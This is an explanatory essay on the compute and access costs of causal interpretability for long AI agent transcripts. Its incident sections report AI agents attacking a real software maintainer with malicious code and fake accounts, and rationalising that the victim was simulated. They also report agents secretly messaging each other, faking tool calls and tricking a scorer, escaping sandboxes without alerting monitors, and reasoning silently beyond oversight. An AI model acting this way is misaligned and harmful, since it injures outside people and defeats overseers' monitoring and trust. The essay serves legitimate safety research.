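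Those tests used short prompts. In a preliminary experiment with longer text, they trained a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a context of 8,192 tokens. About 0.4% of the links were active, and the model found a fact hidden in long filler 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a version with ordinary attention. They did not trace any circuits at this length and call contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens an open challenge for interpretability.

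At 8,192 tokens, 0.4% is roughly 16 links per position in each head. If the share stayed the same at 128,000 tokens, each position would have about 250, and the total would still grow with the square of the length. The growth would become linear only if the number of links per position levelled off, which the experiment doesn't test. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) covers lengths of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, but it measures task performance in models without such retraining and keeps at least 5% of the attention.

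The bigger drawback is that a circuit in the retrained model may not exist in the original. On two standard tasks, 40% to 50% of the most important heads in GPT-2 were the same before and after retraining. For individual links the overlap was only 5% to 10%, against 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expect this because they aim for a simpler computation with the same performance. But a developer can't rely on the sparse copy to explain an incident involving the original model, and would need to have deployed the sparse model in the first place.

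### Finding the strong links in an unchanged model

Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, look for a small set of links in a model without retraining it. Their method is another search by halves, this time over attention scores:

1. **Divide the text into blocks** of 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence.
2. **Divide the keys into k ranges** for each block of queries, and split each range in two.
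3. **Score each half** by the strongest match between the queries and one block in that half. Keep the best k halves and split them again, until each range is a single block.
4. **Run the model with only the surviving links.** Find the smallest k at which it still writes the same next two tokens.

The method's running time grows as T log T and its memory use grows in proportion to T, so it never has to store a full attention grid. It removed 97% to 99% of the links on reasoning traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In tests with a fact hidden in up to 20,000 tokens of filler, it removed 90% to 96% of the links in Google's Gemma 3 1B, and the route from the fact to the output remained visible.

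Step 3 uses one block to represent a whole range, so the search can discard a strong link elsewhere in that range. Step 4 is a kind of intervention, but it tests all the surviving links together and requires only two tokens to match. A set of links could preserve the next two tokens and still lose whatever decides the answer a page later.

Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the method, which also leaves out the MLP layers and the residual stream. As the text grew, they found it harder to identify heads that concentrate on a few passages, and different heads stood out at different lengths. With a fixed k, the method prunes late positions more heavily because more text precedes them. With stronger pruning, the model then failed to retrieve facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens.

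The number of connections a model needs depends heavily on how much of its behaviour they have to reproduce. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) required the full set of next-token probabilities. They ranked the connections in 13 models by size, kept only the largest and measured how much the output changed. The error fell steadily as they kept more connections, rather than dropping sharply once a small core was included. In one 7-billion-parameter model, keeping about 30% of the connections preserved the most likely token, but reproducing all the probabilities took far more.

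Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that a better ranking might find smaller sets. They also compared predictions at different points in a passage. In three of the five models tested, later predictions needed fewer connections, perhaps because the earlier text had narrowed what could come next. This is somewhat encouraging for work on long texts, but the passages had fewer than 50 words, so the trend may not continue over thousands of tokens.

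### Grouping steps across traces

A researcher with many traces of the same problem can also treat similar steps as one unit. The usual procedure is to split each trace into short steps and merge those with similar meanings. For example, "2 divides the product" and "so the product is even" become one node, and each trace becomes a path through a graph of these nodes. A coarser version labels whole stretches of a trace by strategy. In the base-16 problem, a model often switches between counting bits and converting to decimal to check its work.

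Sampling 1,000 traces of 6,000 tokens each requires generating 6 million tokens, far fewer than the 45 million needed to test every sentence of one trace. This takes about 20 minutes of GPU time at the rate assumed for rollouts. But the graph shows only which steps tend to precede which answers. To find out whether a step changes the answer, the researcher still has to remove it and sample new rollouts.

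Merging also introduces errors. If the program joins any two steps that resemble each other, a chain of small differences can put unrelated steps in one group. It is safer to require each new step to resemble every member of the group. Even then, a model that compares meanings rates "96 − 6 = 90" and "96 − 6 = 80" as almost identical, and grouping them would hide the mistake that determines the answer.

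## What follows for multi-step agent transcripts

Most of the methods described so far start from text that one model wrote after a fixed prompt, but agent transcripts often don't fit that description.

### What agents add besides length

Patching and gradient estimates work the same way on tool results, such as web pages, as on the model's own words, because the model computes activations for both. But a researcher can't resample a tool result, because the model didn't write it, and has to edit or mask it instead to test its influence.

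A bigger problem for regeneration is that once a rollout departs from the original run, the model may make tool calls that have no recorded result, and executing them for real may be dangerous. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, attacked real people while working on a security challenge for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the attack by rerunning parts of the task with a simulator that had no internet access and made up plausible tool results.

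Some models detect such simulations. In a related evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from their replays of the incident because it was too aware of the simulation. A fixed-trace analysis avoids this problem because it can use the original record, which contains the real tool results.

When an agent replaces old context with a summary, which engineers call compaction, the deleted text can affect the model only through that summary. A researcher who traces an action to a line in the summary then has to examine the earlier context to find out why the model wrote that line. Splitting the analysis this way takes less compute. A log of 3 million tokens in 30 contexts needs 30 sweeps of 100,000 tokens each, which together take at most a thirtieth of the compute for one sweep over 3 million.

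The cause of an action can also lie in another agent's transcript. In the same month, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a random sample of 30 agents, they found nine whose assignments led back to a single coordinating agent. A researcher can mask a message from another agent in one recipient's context and measure the effect on that recipient, but measuring the effect on the whole group would mean running hundreds of agents again.

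The record may also be wrong. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in that investigation contained tool calls that agents had deliberately faked, so the recorded command was not the one that ran. A replay would still give the model the right input at those points, because the agents saw only the outputs in the transcript. Missing text affects a replay more, because activations at every later position depend on it, and most of the transcripts appeared to be missing a small amount of activity.

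### The argument for worry

The worry about long transcripts can be set out as four claims:

1. Safety-relevant behaviour increasingly occurs in long agent transcripts.
2. Reading the transcripts is not enough to explain it.
3. Causal analysis at the level of tokens would supply what is missing.
4. The cost of that analysis rules it out.

If all four claims are true, researchers are losing the ability to explain the behaviour that matters most. The claims need separate tests because the evidence for them varies widely.

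### Where the serious incidents happened

The worst incidents of 2026 involved long agent runs. Wijk and colleagues describe most of the Hugging Face transcripts as very long, often with many millions of tokens. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 10 runs out of 122, across several models, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 of 43 for Mythos 5 alone. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

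However, these cases came from unusual conditions. The agents were told to hack something, and their developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets in ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face attack, were impossible to exploit in the permitted way, which pushed agents towards cheating.

Such severe cases also seem to be rare. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems, and nothing else as severe. These counts don't show whether long transcripts account for a growing share of harmful behaviour. Dangerous advice still takes only a short conversation, but a model can hardly break into another company's servers without tools and many steps, so the first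 claim is probably true of break-ins.

### How much the written reasoning leaves out

Models can now do more thinking without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that several of the properties that let one AI system monitor another are declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

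The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, the ability will probably keep growing.

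AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without an alert 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

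A transcript can also contain written reasoning that doesn't explain the model's action. Järviniemi and colleagues looked at runs in which models went ahead with an attack like the one in July. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of these runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

Mythos 5 often wrote, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was a simulated character. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. All the invalid reasons in the investigation supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. A monitor that accepts this kind of reasoning will classify the model as acting within the rules.

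There is still a strong case for reading transcripts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they could not have understood the July incident without reading the reasoning. In the Hugging Face case, agents put great effort into faking their recorded actions but made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, and many wrote openly about tricking the automated scorer. Length may even help the reader, since models that AISI told to leave certain content out of their reasoning found this hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words.

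This advantage may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that heavier use of reinforcement learning could make reasoning less legible, and that training a model to produce pleasing answers could indirectly affect its reasoning too. For now, reading the reasoning explains much of a model's behavior but misses some causes.

### Whether causal analysis would fill the gap

Järviniemi and colleagues edited text to run what may be the most informative causal experiment on a real incident so far. They stopped the original transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and had it compacted into a summary. They then inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. From there, the model either continued the task for up to 50 turns or answered direct questions about the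 maintainer.

After about four facts about the victim were added, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 facts added. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, the attacks fell to 3 in 25.

The edits don't show why the model's answers didn't match its actions. Perhaps the model still represented the maintainer as a real person while it attacked, or perhaps it used that information only when a question required it. Activations could help distinguish these possibilities, and the experiment would take unusually little compute. If the question simply follows the summary, the two kinds of run differ only in the tokens after the summary. Patching 50 final positions at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, after a summary of up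 to 30,000 tokens, would take a few seconds of arithmetic.

Interventions could also help researchers tell whether newer models have become safer or better at recognising tests. In 100 simulated hacking tasks, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which change explains the drop. If researchers could suppress the model's representation of being tested and rerun the tasks, a rise in attacks would point to better test recognition.

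Such interventions may not work. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an attempt to change an agent's choice by editing the residual stream over the last dozen or so tokens of its reasoning. A classifier using these activations predicted how decisively the model would choose with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used length. Yet pushing the activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push of equal size. In contrast, edits to the written reasoning had strong effects.

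That experiment tested only a simple kind of edit in one place, so a better intervention might succeed. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a more targeted one, locating attention heads that carry a sub-goal and transplanting their outputs into a fresh context to steer the model towards that sub-goal. It also swaps a head's queries, which changes what the head looks for, or its keys and values, which changes the information available to it. Tests like these could show how an agent selects its next step, using only a few positions.

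Both studies chose in advance where to intervene. A complete account of a long transcript would need much more, and Anthropic's researchers cautioned in 2025 that their feature graphs could miss safety-relevant computation. Attention is one likely gap, because the graphs hold it fixed and an agent's action may depend on which line of a tool result the model attended to. The third of the four claims has the least evidence. Causal analysis can answer some narrow questions that reading the transcript can't, but no published work shows that it would explain an incident like the one in July.

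### Finding the decision points

Even if a full token-by-token analysis takes too much compute, a researcher may need to explain only a few steps. In the July incident, the submission of malicious code was an obvious place to start. But a visible action can result from a choice the model made much earlier.

A researcher could look for that choice by applying the halving search to whole turns, restarting the task from different points and counting how often the attack still happens. A 60-turn transcript would need about seven starting points, or 700 rollouts at 100 per point, compared with 15,000 for testing every sentence in a 150-sentence transcript. The search assumes that the risk jumps at one turn, but a gradual drift may have no decisive turn. Järviniemi and colleagues found a drift of this kind in Mythos 5, which became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on,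 although the evidence did not support this.

Researchers have to find the right transcript before they can intervene on it. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts began with an automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. An earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a group that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that group.

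Wijk and colleagues had far more transcript text than they could read. They spent six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol agents, often with many sub-agents, to look for patterns and pick out passages for people to check. They also matched messages on the shared board to the agents that had written and read them. To check how complete their data was, they looked for the action that had produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages. They estimate that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

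The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A researcher who relies on such agents to choose decision points could therefore run a careful causal experiment at the wrong point in the transcript. AISI's *Transect* (2026) helps by turning a transcript into an interactive report in which a reviewer can follow the run, see which parts may need attention and check the automated judgements against the original passages.

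Researchers with access to a model's features can also narrow the search with contrastive prompts, which differ in the property under study. Anthropic's interpretability team did this for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, setting aside features that responded equally to both versions. The team still calls studying transcripts through features unwieldy, because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. Contrastive prompts also reveal only the differences that researchers thought to build into them.

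### What one transcript would cost

The example here is a 30,000-token transcript with 60 turns, half from the model and half from its tools. The model wrote 6,000 of the tokens, in 150 sentences. The costs below are for the same 8-billion-parameter model and GPU speed as before, on an H100 rented at an assumed $3 an hour. Rental prices vary, and the costs scale with them.

| Method | GPU time | Cost | What it requires |
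|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sweep of the residual stream, with stored values | 106 hours | $320 | Weights |
| Exact sweep of all attention heads, with stored values | 3,400 hours | $10,000 | Weights |
| Patching each turn as a block, at every layer | 46 minutes | $2.30 | Weights |
| Attribution patching | 9 seconds | Less than 1 cent | Weights |
| Resampling each sentence, up to the next tool call | 50 minutes | $2.50 | A model that continues partial traces |
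| Resampling each sentence, to the end of the task | 65 hours | $200 | The same, plus a tool simulator |
| Graph of turn-averaged features | 12 hours | $37 | Weights and trained autoencoders |

All the patching methods also need an aligned comparison prompt, which is hard to make if a tool returns a different page.

The two resampling figures assume 100 rollouts per sentence. Generation is slower than in the earlier example because a model like Llama 3.1 8B stores about 4 GB of keys and values for a context of this length. Perhaps 20 rollouts fit on one GPU at a time, which gives about 1,000 tokens a second. If each rollout stops at the next tool call, it needs at most about 200 tokens, and nobody has to simulate the tool's response. This version suits questions like "why did it run that command?", but it misses effects that appear only in later turns.

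In the longer version, the simulator writes 180 million tokens of tool results, four times as many as the agent writes. The $200 price assumes a simulator as small as the agent. A more capable one at $10 per million tokens would raise the price to about $1,850, but a weak one might make the rollouts too unrealistic to be useful.

Training the features adds about $18 for a turn-averaged autoencoder like that of Der and colleagues. A group would probably have to train its own autoencoder on agent transcripts, because many of their turns are file lists or error messages rather than conversation. The transcoders for a detailed feature graph would cost about $11,500 for a 9-billion-parameter model.

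A small independent group with a budget of $10,000 could afford nearly everything in the table for one transcript, even if its software ran several times slower than assumed. It could not afford to patch every neuron at every position, which would cost about $4.5 million. It also could not afford a residual-stream sweep over 100 prompt pairs, which would cost $32,000, but attribution patching over the same pairs would cost less than a dollar.

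Exact sweeps become much more expensive on larger models, but gradient methods remain cheap. For Llama 3 405B, the residual-stream sweep would cost about $46,000 with stored values. Attribution patching would cost about 30 cents, although the group would need to rent a dozen or more GPUs at once to hold the model. The fourth claim therefore holds for exhaustive, exact analysis but not for the methods that researchers would sensibly try first, whose accuracy at this length is a more serious concern than their price.

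### When access matters more than compute

The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI. That is roughly $310 per transcript, including the work on the message board, and is close to the price of the residual-stream sweep in the table, though the transcripts were often far longer than 30,000 tokens. With that budget, compute would not have been the main obstacle to a causal experiment on a few chosen moments.

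An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators had no access to it, even to send queries. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. The investigators therefore could not use patching, feature graphs, or even resampling, which doesn't require the weights. They could read what the agents had written but could not test how changing one message would have affected what happened next.

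Järviniemi and colleagues could resume Mythos 5 from an edited summary and read its full chain of thought, which let them test how information affected its behaviour. Ordinary customers often can't see the raw reasoning of the newest models, and many services don't let them continue a partial trace.

A group without such access could run the same transcript through an open-weight model and study that model's activations. This would explain the open model's behavior, but that model may have acted for different reasons or not acted at all. In the AISI replays, Opus 5.5 never attacked, while several other models often did from the same summaries. Open models are a better choice when they produced the transcript themselves. A small group can run them as agents in a sealed environment, keep the exact tokens and tool results, and patch the original run without a simulator.

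For closed models, a developer could do the computation and share only the results. Attribution scores for each turn of a transcript take seconds to produce and reveal far less than the weights would. An outside investigator could choose the moments to test and the comparison prompts, then request the scores from the developer, as Wijk and colleagues requested more transcripts from OpenAI. The investigator would still have to trust the developer to run the analysis correctly, unless the agreement also allowed some exact patches as a check.
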